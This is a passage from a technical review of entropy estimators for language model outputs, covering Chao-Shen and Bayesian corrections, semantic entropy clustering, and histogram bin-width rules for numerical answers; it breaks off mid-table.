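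The Chao-Shen estimator uses coverage to correct the entropy. It multiplies each observed share by C, which sets aside some probability for classes that the sample missed. Writing qₖ = C p̂ₖ for the reduced share, it then divides each class's term in the entropy formula by the chance that a class with this probability appears at least once in N answers:

Ĥ(Chao-Shen) = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ / [1 − (1 − qₖ)^N]

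Dividing each observed class's term by the class's chance of appearing in the sample accounts for similar classes that did not appear. If a class had a 50% chance of appearing, the sample probably missed another like it, so its term counts double.

If the hot drinks are divided more finely, into three lattes and two espressos, two senchas and one matcha, and one Assam and one Earl Grey, the plug-in entropy is 1.70 nats. Three of the ten answers are singletons, so C is 0.7, and the share of each singleton falls from 0.10 to 0.07. A class with probability 0.07 has a 52% chance of appearing in ten answers, so the correction raises its term from 0.186 to 0.361. The corrected terms for all six classes add up to 2.15 nats, which raises the effective number from 5.5 to 8.6.

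| Class counts for the ten drinks | Plug-in | Miller-Madow | Chao-Shen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.70 | 1.95 | 2.15 |
| ten classes of 1 | 2.30 | 2.75 | undefined |

The method breaks down in the last row. If every class is a singleton, the estimated coverage and every reduced share are zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Arora and colleagues avoid this by counting one singleton fewer. Ten different answers then give 4.82 nats, whether the model has a hundred possible answers or a million. This is close to the true value for 100 equally likely classes only by coincidence, because the estimate here depends only on N.

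Chao-Shen estimates close to this extreme are sensitive to small changes in the sample. If two of the ten answers share a class, the estimate drops from 4.82 to 3.81, while the plug-in estimate drops only from 2.30 to 2.16. The correction reduces bias but increases variation between samples.

In simulations, the best estimator depends on the number of classes. Arora and colleagues drew ten observations at a time from randomly generated distributions. Miller-Madow had the smallest errors with five classes, the jackknife with ten, and Chao-Shen with 100 or 1,000. Hausser and Strimmer used 1,000 classes and between 10 and 10,000 observations. Chao-Shen was among the best three methods in all four of their scenarios, while the plug-in and Miller-Madow estimates did worst in three. Miller-Madow did better in the fourth, where a few classes held nearly all the probability, roughly as in mode collapse.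 A simple correction may therefore be good enough for a badly collapsed model but far too small for a diverse model it is compared with.

Sampling bias can also exaggerate a published effect. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of whether the grammatical gender of nouns is associated with the adjectives that describe them. They measured the association as a difference between two entropies. For Italian, this difference was 20.0% of its maximum with plug-in estimates but 11.4% with a less biased estimator. The association was still statistically significant in five of the seven languages tested, but it was much weaker than it first appeared.

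### Tests on language model answers

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Chao-Shen estimator to semantic entropy and tested it on real answers. The "alphabet size" is the number of classes of meaning a model could produce in reply to a question.

McCabe and colleagues define coverage as the share of classes seen, whereas the term usually means the total probability of the classes seen. The two can differ widely. If a model gives one answer 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over 50 others, a sample containing only the common answer covers 99% of the probability but about 2% of the classes. The two definitions agree when all classes are equally likely. McCabe and colleagues nevertheless use the Good-Turing formula for their version, dividing the number of occupied classes by C to estimate the total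 number of classes. For the six kinds of drink, that gives 6/0.7, or about 8.6 classes.

To handle samples made up entirely of singletons, they add a second estimate of the number of classes. A separate language model scores how strongly the answers in each pair imply each other, and a calculation on the resulting network gives a class count that need not be a whole number. Their hybrid estimator takes the larger of the two counts, or the network count alone if every class is a singleton, and uses it in place of Good-Turing coverage in the Chao-Shen formula. This always gives an entropy estimate, but the ceiling remains because the network count cannot exceed the number of answers. By the formula, ten singletons cannot give more than about 3.7 nats.

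McCabe and colleagues tested five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Questions in HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 have one correct answer. BioASQ has biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers, and POTATO, which the researchers built themselves, has 131 questions with several correct answers each. They estimated the entropy from ten answers per question and compared it with a reference computed from 100 answers. The reference was "white-box" semantic entropy, which weights each class by the probabilities the model assigned to the sampled texts instead of by counts.

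The hybrid estimator had the lowest mean squared error for all 20 combinations of model and question set. The table gives four of them.

| Questions and model | Plug-in | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, Gemma-2 | 1.64 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| BioASQ, Mistral | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| POTATO, Phi-3.5 | 1.91 | 1.58 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA, Gemma-3 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

For Gemma-2 on BioASQ, the squared error fell by about half, so the typical error fell from 1.28 to 0.88 nats. That is still large, given that the plug-in estimate can't exceed 2.30 nats. For Gemma-3 on HotpotQA, the improvement was tiny because the plug-in estimate was already close to the reference.

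The reference has its own sampling bias. It is calculated as if the classes found in 100 answers were the only ones, so it cannot exceed ln 100. McCabe and colleagues found that white-box entropy is too low in small samples, in much the same way as the plug-in estimate. They defend using 100 answers by showing that each further batch of ten adds little information well before the hundredth. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the hybrid estimator predicts what a larger sample would show, but weaker evidence about the true entropy when a question has hundreds of possible answers.

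The correction can also make the estimate worse. On three POTATO questions, Gemma-3 gave the same answer almost every time, but its one rare alternative turned up within the first ten answers. The hybrid estimate was about ten times too high, even when computed from all 100 answers. For example, a model that gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% has an entropy of 0.06 nats. If the rare answer appears once in ten answers, the plug-in estimate is 0.33 nats and Chao-Shen raises it to 0.53.

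A more accurate entropy estimate is not necessarily the best predictor of wrong answers. McCabe and colleagues also measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Their hybrid entropy ranked above the other estimators of semantic entropy, but their hybrid count of classes, which involves no entropy calculation, ranked at least as well.

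### Bayesian and evidential estimators

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, start from a prior belief about the class probabilities, update it with the sampled answers and average the entropy over the updated belief. However, the prior can determine the estimate. For ten answers that each fall in a different class, a prior that treats every distribution over K classes as equally plausible gives an estimate of 2.10 nats if K is 10, 4.19 if K is 100 and 6.49 if K is 1,000.

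However, Jiao and colleagues proved that estimators based on this family of priors, called Dirichlet priors, do not in general improve on the plug-in estimate. In Hausser and Strimmer's simulations, some of these estimators did very well when probability was spread widely over the classes but failed completely when a few classes held nearly all of it.

Ciosek and colleagues reduce the dependence on the prior in two ways. They use 200 training prompts to learn which numbers of classes are plausible, and they use the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. If a model wrote "Paris" with probability 0.9, the class that means Paris must have a probability of at least 0.9. This constraint makes the method usable even with a single answer. The method also estimates the uncertainty of its result, so a researcher can stop early on easy prompts and sample more answers to hard ones.

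On average, the method needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' to detect wrong answers equally well. The advantage was largest in very small samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.74 with two answers and 0.76 with five, compared with 0.67 and 0.73 for the plug-in estimate. Ciosek and colleagues did not test whether the entropy estimates were closer to the true values, so it is still unclear how useful the method is for measuring diversity.

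*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) addresses a loss of information in white-box semantic entropy, which rescales the probabilities of the observed classes to sum to 1 and so discards the probability of everything the sample missed. In the paper's example, a model answers a question about whose coronation a march was written for. One class, George VI, has a probability of 0.5 and three others have 0.1 each, leaving 0.2 unseen. In a second scenario, all four probabilities are half as large, leaving 0.6 unseen. Rescaling gives the four classes the same probabilities in both cases, so the semantic entropy is 1.07 nats in each.

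Evidential semantic entropy keeps the unseen probability and divides it equally among all the meanings under consideration, including one labelled "other answers". It also lets a vague answer such as "Queen Elizabeth" support more than one specific meaning. The two scenarios then score 1.27 and 1.52 nats. The method can give a non-zero score when all the sampled answers agree. When asked who created the fictional Sergeant Cuff, a Falcon model answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins. The semantic entropy was zero, but about 20% of the probability lay on answers outside the sample, and the evidential score was 0.33 nats.

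Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues ran 40 experiments, covering ten models and four question sets with five answers per question. Against each of seven alternatives, their method predicted errors better in significantly more than half of the experiments. It needs access to the model's probabilities and suits only short answers. A long answer can be worded in many ways, so most of the probability lies on texts outside the sample, even if they all mean the same thing. The score is the entropy of a modified partition, with one class for all unseen meanings and extra classes for vague answers, so it should not be compared directly with a corrected semantic entropy.

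### Corrections take the partition as given

The Miller-Madow, Chao-Shen, hybrid and Bayesian estimators all estimate the entropy that an unlimited sample would give for the chosen partition. They don't test whether the partition is sensible, and with a bad partition the correction can make the estimate worse. In a case like the BSkyB launch date, suppose that a model's answers always mean the same date, and that ten samples contain "1998" seven times and three other wordings once each. The entropy of the meanings is zero, but if the equivalence test separates all four wordings, the plug-in entropy is 0.94 nats. Chao-Shen raises this to 1.43 nats because the three singletons increase its estimate of the probability of unseen meanings.

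McCabe and colleagues' experiment could not have detected clustering errors, because they held the cluster labels fixed and used the same kind of clustering for the 100-answer reference as for the ten-answer estimates. If the clustering splits one meaning into several, both figures are too high, and an estimator can appear accurate by reproducing the reference's error. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that overly strict clustering can raise the final figure even though the plug-in estimator lowers it. The two errors may partly cancel in a small sample, and correcting only the sampling bias would then make the result worse.

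A published entropy is much easier to check if the paper also reports the number of answers, occupied classes and singletons for each prompt. Readers can use the first two to apply or undo the Miller-Madow correction, and can calculate the Good-Turing coverage from the numbers of singletons and answers. When coverage is low, they can check whether the singletons are new answers or new wordings of old ones.

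## Choosing a bin width when the answers are numbers

Statisticians have designed several formulas for setting the bin width of a histogram of numbers. If these formulas can help measure the entropy of language model outputs, they should help when the answers are numerical. They work fairly well for estimating the differential entropy of a smooth density from one sample. However, they give misleading results when used to compare the discrete entropies of two models, and they fail when a model keeps giving the same number, as many models do.

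### What the standard rules minimise

A bin-width rule calculates the width from the sample itself. The best-known rule comes from Scott (1979), in *On optimal and data-based histograms*:

w = 3.49 σ N^(−1/3)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers and N is the number of answers. The Freedman-Diaconis rule, from 1981, uses the interquartile range (IQR), which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles:

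w = 2 × IQR × N^(−1/3)

The Freedman-Diaconis rule is less sensitive to outliers than Scott's because a few extreme answers can inflate the standard deviation but hardly move the quartiles. For a normal density the interquartile range is 1.35σ, so the Freedman-Diaconis width is 2.70 σ N^(−1/3), about a quarter narrower than Scott's.

Both rules try to minimise the integrated squared error of the density, meaning the squared gap between the histogram and the true curve, added up along the line. This error has two sources. In narrow bins the bar heights are noisy. The height nₖ/(Nw) has a variance of about pₖ/(Nw²), and adding that up over bins of width w gives 1/(Nw). Wide bins flatten the slope of the curve, which adds (w²/12) ∫ f′(x)² dx. The sum of the two is smallest when

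w³ = 6 / (N ∫ f′(x)² dx)

For a normal density the integral equals 1/(4√π σ³), which gives the constant 3.49. Other densities have other constants. For a uniform density the slope is zero everywhere, so the formula gives an infinite width, as Watts and Crow note.

This derivation does not involve entropy. The resolution bias of an entropy estimate depends on ∫ f′²/f, and dividing by f gives more weight to regions where the density is low. The squared-error criterion does not divide by f, so a width that suits one criterion may not suit the other.

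### How far off Scott's width is for entropy

For a normal density the comparison is easy to make. Moddemeijer gives the average error of the histogram estimate Ĥ + ln w, with K bins, as

bias ≈ −(K − 1)/(2N) + (w/σ)²/24

The first term is the sampling bias and the second is the resolution bias, both derived in earlier sections. Moddemeijer's histogram covers three standard deviations on each side of the mean, so K is 6σ/w. If we ignore the −1, the two errors cancel when 3σ/(Nw) equals w²/(24σ²), which happens at

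w = 72^(1/3) σ N^(−1/3) ≈ 4.16 σ N^(−1/3)

Scott's width is only 16% narrower than this. Both widths depend on the same power of N because each balances an error proportional to 1/(Nw) against one proportional to w². The constants, 3.49 and 4.16, are close more by coincidence, and only for the normal density.

The next table applies the formula to 100 answers. All errors are in nats.

| Width | Bins across ±3σ | Sampling bias | Resolution bias | Total |
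|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 24 | −0.115 | +0.003 | −0.112 |
| 0.58σ (Freedman-Diaconis) | 10.3 | −0.047 | +0.014 | −0.033 |
| 0.75σ (Scott) | 8.0 | −0.035 | +0.024 | −0.011 |
| 0.90σ (errors roughly cancel) | 6.7 | −0.028 | +0.033 | +0.005 |
| 1.5σ | 4 | −0.015 | +0.094 | +0.079 |

These errors need to be compared with the random variation between samples. Moddemeijer found that for a normal density the variance of the estimate is about 1/(2N) and hardly depends on the bin width. With 100 answers the standard deviation is therefore about 0.07 nats, six times the bias at Scott's width, so any of the three middle rows would do. Moddemeijer similarly found that an earlier method's repeated search for the best amount of smoothing hardly improved the result.

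Once a researcher corrects for sampling bias, somewhat narrower bins do better. The Miller-Madow correction removes most of the sampling bias but leaves the resolution bias, so at Scott's width the estimate is now about 0.024 nats too high. But narrowing the bins too far leaves many of them nearly empty, and the formula for sampling bias is then inaccurate. For 256 samples, the formula assigns about 0.0020 nats of bias to every bin, while Moddemeijer's exact figure for a bin with a probability of 0.0001 is only 0.0004. With 100 roughly normal answers and a Miller-Madow correction, a width of half a standard deviation seems a sensible compromise. It leaves a resolution bias of 0.01 nats and puts about eight answers in the average bin.

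### When the answers are not normal

Models asked for normally distributed numbers don't produce them. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) collected 1,024 independent draws from each of several models. For a standard normal target, all four models in their main test, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test by a very large margin. Samples from Qwen3-14B clustered about half a standard deviation to either side of the mean, whereas a normal density peaks only at the mean. When Zhao and colleagues requested each number in a separate call, none of the 11 models they tested passed their test for the normal distribution either.

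Both rules can give bins that are too wide when the answers have two peaks, because the distance between the peaks counts as spread. Suppose 1,000 answers form two equal clusters centred on −0.5 and 0.5, each normal with a standard deviation of 0.05. The overall standard deviation is 0.50, so Scott's width is 0.18, or 3.5 times the standard deviation within each cluster. The Freedman-Diaconis width is larger, about 0.20, because the quartiles fall in different clusters. At Scott's width, the estimated differential entropy is about 0.35 nats too high, averaged over bin starting points. The random error in a sample of this size is only about 0.02 nats, so nearly all of the error comes from the bin width.

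Hall and Morton proposed a rule that targets entropy directly. A researcher can't simply pick the width that gives the lowest value of Ĥ + ln w, since that value falls without limit as the bins narrow. Their method adds a penalty for each occupied bin and picks the width that minimises

Ĥ + ln w + (occupied bins)/N

The penalty is about twice the Miller-Madow correction, so half of it offsets the sampling bias and the other half adds an upward error of about K/(2N). This error grows as the bins narrow, while the resolution bias, also positive, grows as they widen. The penalised entropy is lowest at a width between these extremes. For a normal density with bins covering three standard deviations on either side of the mean, that width is about 3.30 σ N^(−1/3), again close to Scott's. For the two clusters it is near 0.02, about a ninth of Scott's width, because the penalised entropy depends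 on the detail inside each cluster, not on the gap between them.

In Hall and Morton's simulations with 100 draws from a standard normal density, the median chosen width was 0.7, compared with 0.75 from Scott's rule. The choice was noisy, and a quarter of the samples gave a width of 0.9 or more. Hall and Morton smoothed the penalised values across neighbouring widths because the unsmoothed curve was bumpy. At the chosen width, the ordinary estimate was 0.035 nats too low on average, with a root mean squared error of 0.089 nats. A researcher could instead report the penalised value itself, which had a slightly larger error for the normal density (0.093 nats) but a clearly smaller one for a density with much heavier tails and only 50 draws (0.159 against 0.247 nats).

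### Why histograms stop at one dimension

Hall and Morton also analyzed the case where each answer is a point in several dimensions, such as a pair of coordinates. In d dimensions the number of bins grows as w^(−d), so the sampling bias is proportional to 1/(Nw^d), while the resolution bias is still proportional to w². If we choose the width to balance them, both biases shrink as N^(−2/(d + 2)), and the random error shrinks as N^(−1/2).

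In one dimension, the bias shrinks as N^(−2/3), faster than the random error, so it becomes negligible with enough answers. In two dimensions, both shrink at the same rate, so the bias never becomes negligible. In three or more dimensions, the bias shrinks more slowly than the random error and eventually dominates. This simplified argument assumes thin tails. Heavy tails make the bias worse, even in one dimension, because they spread answers over many nearly empty bins.

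Kernel estimators, which place a smooth bump on each answer and add the bumps up, do better than histograms and have no arbitrary bin edges. In Hall and Morton's analysis, their error from smoothing is proportional to w⁴, and the balanced bias shrinks as N^(−4/(d + 4)), which is faster than the random error in up to three dimensions if the tails are thin enough. With 100 draws from a one-dimensional normal distribution, Hall and Morton's kernel estimator had a typical error of 0.070 nats, about as low as the random variation allows. Text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, far too many for either method.

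### A rough density can give a good entropy

A smooth histogram is the wrong goal when choosing a bin width to estimate entropy. Paninski and Yajima prove in *Undersmoothed kernel entropy estimators* that an entropy estimate can be accurate even when the density estimate behind it is too rough to be useful on its own.

Paninski and Yajima's estimator centres a rectangular block of width w on each of the N answers and adds the blocks up. They let w shrink as fast as 1/N. Only a few blocks then overlap at any point, however large the sample, so the estimated density stays noisy and never approaches the true curve. Entropy averages over the whole line, so these local errors can largely cancel, but only after their systematic part is removed. Putting the rough density into the usual formula, −u ln u, would give an entropy that is much too low. Paninski and Yajima replace this function with another,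 whose values they choose by numerical optimisation to keep the worst possible error small.

The gain comes from less smoothing. Wide blocks raise the entropy estimate, as wide bins do, so it is best to use the narrowest blocks that keep the sampling error acceptable. To show this, Paninski and Yajima used a density that alternates between 2 and 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, with as many peaks as there were samples. Its true entropy is −ln 2, or about −0.69 nats. Their estimator came close to this value in samples of up to ten million, while estimates based on the gaps between neighbouring answers stayed much too high.

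They picked this density because it is hard for the rival method, and they note that the gap method can perform better when a density has unbounded peaks. Few studies of language models collect more than a thousand numbers per prompt, so the theorem is useful mainly for showing that, with a good correction for sampling bias, the bins should be narrower than those that make the histogram look best.

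### The trap of a separate width for each model

The most serious mistake with bin-width rules is to apply a rule separately to each model's answers and then compute the discrete entropy of the resulting counts. This removes the difference the researcher wants to measure. The mistake is easy to make because plotting software often applies a rule automatically to whatever data it receives.

The algebra is short. For a normal density, h is 1.42 + ln σ, and the discrete entropy is approximately h − ln w. With Scott's width,

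H ≈ 1.42 + ln σ − ln(3.49 σ N^(−1/3)) = 0.17 + (1/3) ln N

The standard deviation cancels because bin width grows in proportion to the spread of the answers, so widely scattered answers occupy about as many bins as tightly packed ones. The table compares two models whose answers are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The first row assumes 100 answers, and the other rows assume an unlimited number. All entropies are in nats.

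| Quantity | σ = 1 | σ = 0.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete entropy, Scott's width for each model | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Discrete entropy, common width of 0.1 | 3.72 | 1.46 | 2.26 |
| Differential entropy | 1.42 | −0.88 | 2.30 |

With the common width, the effective number is 41 for the first model and 4.3 for the second. With separate widths, it is about 5.5 for both.

Using a separate bin width for each model is misleading only if the researcher compares entropies computed straight from the counts. Adding ln w to each entropy, where w is that model's bin width, restores the lost spread. A common width can bias the estimates. Bins of 0.1 divide the broader model's answers into about 60 classes, and with 100 answers the plug-in estimate for that model would be about 0.3 nats too low.

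Watts and Crow treat the same cancellation as a useful property. They found that under Scott's formula the discrete entropy of several standard densities depends only on the number of data points, and they generalise this to H = (1/M) ln N, where M is a number between 1 and 3. They then choose the bin width that makes M equal to 2, so every histogram of 100 points has an entropy of about 2.30 nats. This suits their aim of drawing clear histograms and treating different variables equally, but it also means that the entropy contains almost no information about the spread of the data.

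The choice of rule can change the entropy a lot. In one of their examples, they binned 7,202 incomes in three ways. M was 2.4 with a refined version of Scott's formula, 2.8 with Scott's rule and 5.6 with the default setting of a statistics package. By their relation, the entropies were about 3.7, 3.2 and 1.6 nats, respectively.

Readers can use M to check a published comparison. Dividing ln N by the reported entropy in nats gives about 2.7 for 100 normal answers binned by Scott's rule. If the ratio is nearly the same for every model in a table, the bin width may have been set separately for each model. Unequal sample sizes are another warning sign, because under Scott's rule, going from 100 answers to 1,000 raises the entropy by 0.77 nats even if the model hasn't changed.

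Scott's rule would hide the difference in spread between models in the heights that Zhao and colleagues collected. They asked six models to write 1,000 image descriptions each, with the people's heights following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The actual standard deviations ranged from 0.9 cm for Llama 3.3 to 5.6 cm for DeepSeek-V3.2. If we treat the heights as normal, Scott's rule gives bins of 0.31 cm for Llama and 1.95 cm for DeepSeek, and both models have an entropy of about 2.5 nats. With 1 cm bins, the entropy is 1.36 nats for Llama and 3.14 nats for DeepSeek, compared with 3.72 nats for the target distribution.

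Rounding would also complicate using a separate bin width for each model. If the models wrote heights in whole centimetres, each of Llama's 0.31 cm bins would hold at most one possible height, while most of DeepSeek's would hold two. Llama's entropy would then be 1.36 nats and DeepSeek's about 2.5. DeepSeek's entropy would correctly be higher, but the size of the gap would depend on how the rule's bin widths lined up with whole centimetres.

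### Estimating entropy without bins

Researchers can avoid the choice of width with the nearest-neighbour estimator, which Kozachenko and Leonenko introduced in 1987 and Watts and Crow use to set their bins. For each answer, let λᵢ be the distance to the closest other answer. In one dimension the estimate is

ĥ = (1/N) Σ ln λᵢ + ln[2(N − 1)] + γ

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The idea is that an interval reaching a distance λᵢ to each side of an answer contains about one of the N − 1 others. The density there is therefore roughly 1/[2(N − 1)λᵢ]. Averaging minus the logarithm of this density gives the first two terms, and γ corrects a systematic error in using a single neighbour.

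The estimator adapts to two narrow clusters without any setting, because the distances inside each cluster are small however wide the gap between them. But it has more random error. Watts and Crow give 1.28/√N as a rule of thumb for the standard deviation, which is 0.13 nats for 100 answers, nearly twice the figure for a histogram of a normal density. Using the distance to the k-th nearest answer instead of the nearest reduces this error but increases smoothing.

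### What repeated values do to the rules

All of these methods assume that the answers come from a density, under which the chance of getting exactly the same number twice is zero. But language models often repeat numbers. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of cases for the range from 1 to 100, and Jang and colleagues found that it answered 7 in 97% of cases for the range from 1 to 10.

In both cases the interquartile range is zero, because fewer than a quarter of the answers lie on each side of the most common answer and both quartiles therefore equal it. The Freedman-Diaconis width is then zero and the number of bins is infinite. This always happens when the most common answer accounts for more than three quarters of the answers. When it accounts for between half and three quarters, this happens only if fewer than a quarter of the answers lie on each side of it.

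Scott's rule still works when the answers are somewhat more concentrated, but the width it gives means little. If 156 of 200 answers are 42 and the other 44 are 37, the standard deviation is 2.1 and Scott's width is 1.2. If the other 44 are 73 instead, the width rises to 7.7. The discrete entropy with one class per integer is 0.53 nats in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how far apart the two numbers are. Scott's rule fails completely when a model gives the same answer every time. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3, with its reasoning step switched off, returned only 42 for the range from 1 to 100.

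Such a model has no finite differential entropy. If 78% of the probability is on one point, narrower bins cannot split it, so the discrete entropy levels off while ln w keeps falling, and their sum falls without limit. Any differential entropy reported in this case mostly reflects the bin width.

Nearest-neighbour estimates fail for a related reason. They use the logarithm of the distance between answers, which is minus infinity when two answers are identical. Watts and Crow found that coarse recording had produced so many ties in a set of 272 measurements of the Old Faithful geyser that only a few per cent of the points had a usable nearest neighbour. When they used more distant neighbours, the estimate became stable beyond the eighth, with more than 60% of the points in use.

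That repair works for a smooth quantity recorded coarsely, but not for mode collapse. Because 156 of the answers are 42, each of them has 155 others at distance zero, and the first non-zero distance is to the 156th neighbour. With that many neighbours, the estimate averages over most of the sample. Dropping the tied answers would be worse, because they are the evidence of collapse.

Repetition is also common in numbers that look continuous. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer exam-style questions and state their confidence as an integer from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its most common value made up 36% to 68% of the replies. The entropies ranged from 0.66 to 1.30 nats, equivalent to 1.9 to 3.7 equally likely values. These figures pool one reply per question over thousands of questions, so they measure how coarsely a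 model uses the scale, not how much its replies vary when it is asked the same question twice. For every model, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers more efficiently on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the scale from 0 to 100.

Other studies found similar rounding. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), which covers confidence in translations, two models gave only multiples of 0.1, although they were free to give finer values. *One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that when models gave investment advice without searching the web, 89% to 100% of the percentages they allocated were multiples of 5.

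When answers tend to be multiples of 5, a calculated bin width can group them unevenly. Bins of width 7 starting at zero put 0 and 5 together, leave 10 alone, put 15 and 20 together, and leave 25 alone. The entropy then depends on which multiples share a bin. Bins of width 5 or less avoid this problem because each holds at most one multiple of 5.

### Using the listed values as classes

When answers repeat, the simplest partition is one class for each distinct number. Data from Gu and colleagues show what binning would lose. They asked two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the base model and one with further training in reasoning, for a random digit from 0 to 9. The reasoning version answered without a reasoning step. They read the probability of each digit directly from the model, so the entropies below have no sampling bias.

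| Model | One class per digit | Pairs (0–1, 2–3 and so on) | Pairs, plus ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.26 | 1.59 | 2.28 |
| Reasoning | 1.01 | 0.86 | 1.56 |

The base model's probabilities are fairly even, so merging the digits into pairs lowers its entropy by nearly ln 2, and adding ln 2 back almost restores the original value. The reasoning model gives the digit 3 a probability of 69%, but 2 only about 1%. Merging those two loses little entropy, so adding ln 2 overshoots the original value by 0.55 nats. The correction for bin width assumes that probability is spread evenly within each bin, which is false when a model strongly favours one number. Merging also shrinks the entropy gap between the models from 1.26 nats to 0.73.

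Wide bins can hide a preference. Ansari found that instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, almost never pick multiples of 10, while their base versions pick them about as often as a uniform choice would. If the bins are 1–10, 11–20 and so on, each contains exactly one multiple of 10, so the histogram would not show this difference.

When listing the values, "0.5", "0.50" and "one half" belong in one class because they are the same number. Precision matters more when models differ in how many decimals they write. Suppose two models have the same smooth spread, but one writes two decimals and the other three. The second has ten times as many possible answers, and its entropy could be up to 2.30 nats higher for that reason alone. Rounding every answer to two decimals before counting removes the difference. This is equivalent to using bins of width 0.01 centred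 on the values that models are most likely to write.

Authors also need to state how they treat replies that aren't valid numbers. When Ansari asked a small Qwen3 model for an integer from 1 to 30, the probability of a bare, valid integer was only 15%. An entropy calculated over valid answers alone would leave out most of that model's replies. Authors can report the share of valid answers alongside the entropy, or count invalid replies as a separate class.

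Some models can supply a finer number than the one they write. For Qwen3-32B, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) replaces each stated confidence with a probability-weighted average over the digits the model might have written. Across a set of questions, the stated confidences took at most 12 distinct values, while the averages took at least 630. With so few ties, bin-width rules and nearest-neighbour estimates become usable again. But the resulting entropy measures how the model's average confidence varies between questions, so a question on which the probability was split evenly between 20 and 80 would contribute a single value of 50.

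A sample may also mix one favourite number with a genuinely continuous remainder, for instance if a model often answers 0.5 and otherwise writes long decimals. The chain rule allows a researcher to treat the two parts separately. If the favourite has probability q, then

H = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + (1 − q) H(rest)

where H(rest) is the entropy of the other answers, in bins of a common width that leave the favourite out. With q at 0.78, as for GPT-4o's 42, the choice between the favourite and everything else contributes 0.53 nats, and the entropy of the rest counts at only 22% of its value. Halving the bin width for the rest then adds at most 0.15 nats to the total, compared with 0.69 for a fully continuous sample. Reporting q and H(rest) separately shows a reader how much of the figure depends on the bins.

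## Grouping answers by meaning

Bin-width rules need numerical distances, which written answers such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" don't have. Semantic entropy instead groups answers by testing whether pairs of them mean the same thing. A stricter test usually raises the entropy, as narrower bins do, but no formula can calculate the right strictness from the sample.

### From sampled answers to an entropy

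Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it in 2024 with a version that needs no access to a model's probabilities. Both versions start by sampling several answers to one question.

The next step tests pairs of answers for two-way entailment, which means that each answer entails the other. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Wilde died in Paris in 1900" entails "Wilde died in Paris", but the reverse fails because Wilde could have died there in a different year. McCabe and colleagues describe two ways to run the test. Kuhn and colleagues used a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels the relation between two texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and both answers and asked it for one of the same three labels.

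A greedy procedure, which never revises an earlier assignment, then builds the clusters. As Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues explain in *Functional Entropy* (2026), the first answer opens a cluster and represents it. The procedure compares each later answer with the representatives of the existing clusters, adds it to a cluster that matches, and opens a new one if none does. Clustering 11 answers takes 10 comparisons if they all match and 55 if none do.

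Each answer belongs to exactly one cluster. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* that an answer might fit more than one, but they keep the assumption, as Kuhn and colleagues did. Without it, clusters could overlap and their probabilities could add up to more than 1.

The last step computes the entropy. The count version uses each cluster's share of the answers, which gives the plug-in estimate with its usual small-sample bias. The probability version estimates the probability of cluster k as

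pₖ ≈ (total probability of the sampled answers in cluster k) / (total probability of all sampled answers)

and puts these values into −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

Long answers get little weight in the probability version, because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 30-token answer has a probability of 0.04. Researchers often replace the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers.

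For short answers, the choice between counts and probabilities seems to matter little. McCabe and colleagues compared the two sets of cluster shares for 20 combinations of model and question set, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them never exceeded 0.018. Probabilities helped mainly when a very rare answer appeared in a small sample, because counts give it too much weight.

The earliest published figures came from yet another formula. Aichberger and colleagues describe Kuhn and colleagues' estimator as an average of −ln p over sampled clusters, which requires drawing clusters directly from the distribution of meanings. A language model generates only texts, so the cluster probabilities must be estimated first. Aichberger and colleagues call the original estimator improper and found that estimating the cluster distribution first gave better results. Readers who compare a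 figure from 2023 with a later one need to know which formula produced each.

### Three answers in three orders

A test can divide answers into non-overlapping classes only if it is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, proves that true logical equivalence is transitive. A model's judgments of equivalence may not be, and the greedy procedure can then produce different clusters depending on which answer comes first. According to Liu, Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged this.

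Suppose a model answers a question about the depth of a lake with "about 100 metres", "about 105 metres" and "about 110 metres". The equivalence test accepts a difference of 5 metres but not one of 10, so the middle answer matches both of the others, which don't match each other. The model gave the three answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 when divided by their total.

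| First answer | Clusters | Entropy from counts | Entropy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | {100, 105} and {110} | 0.64 | 0.45 |
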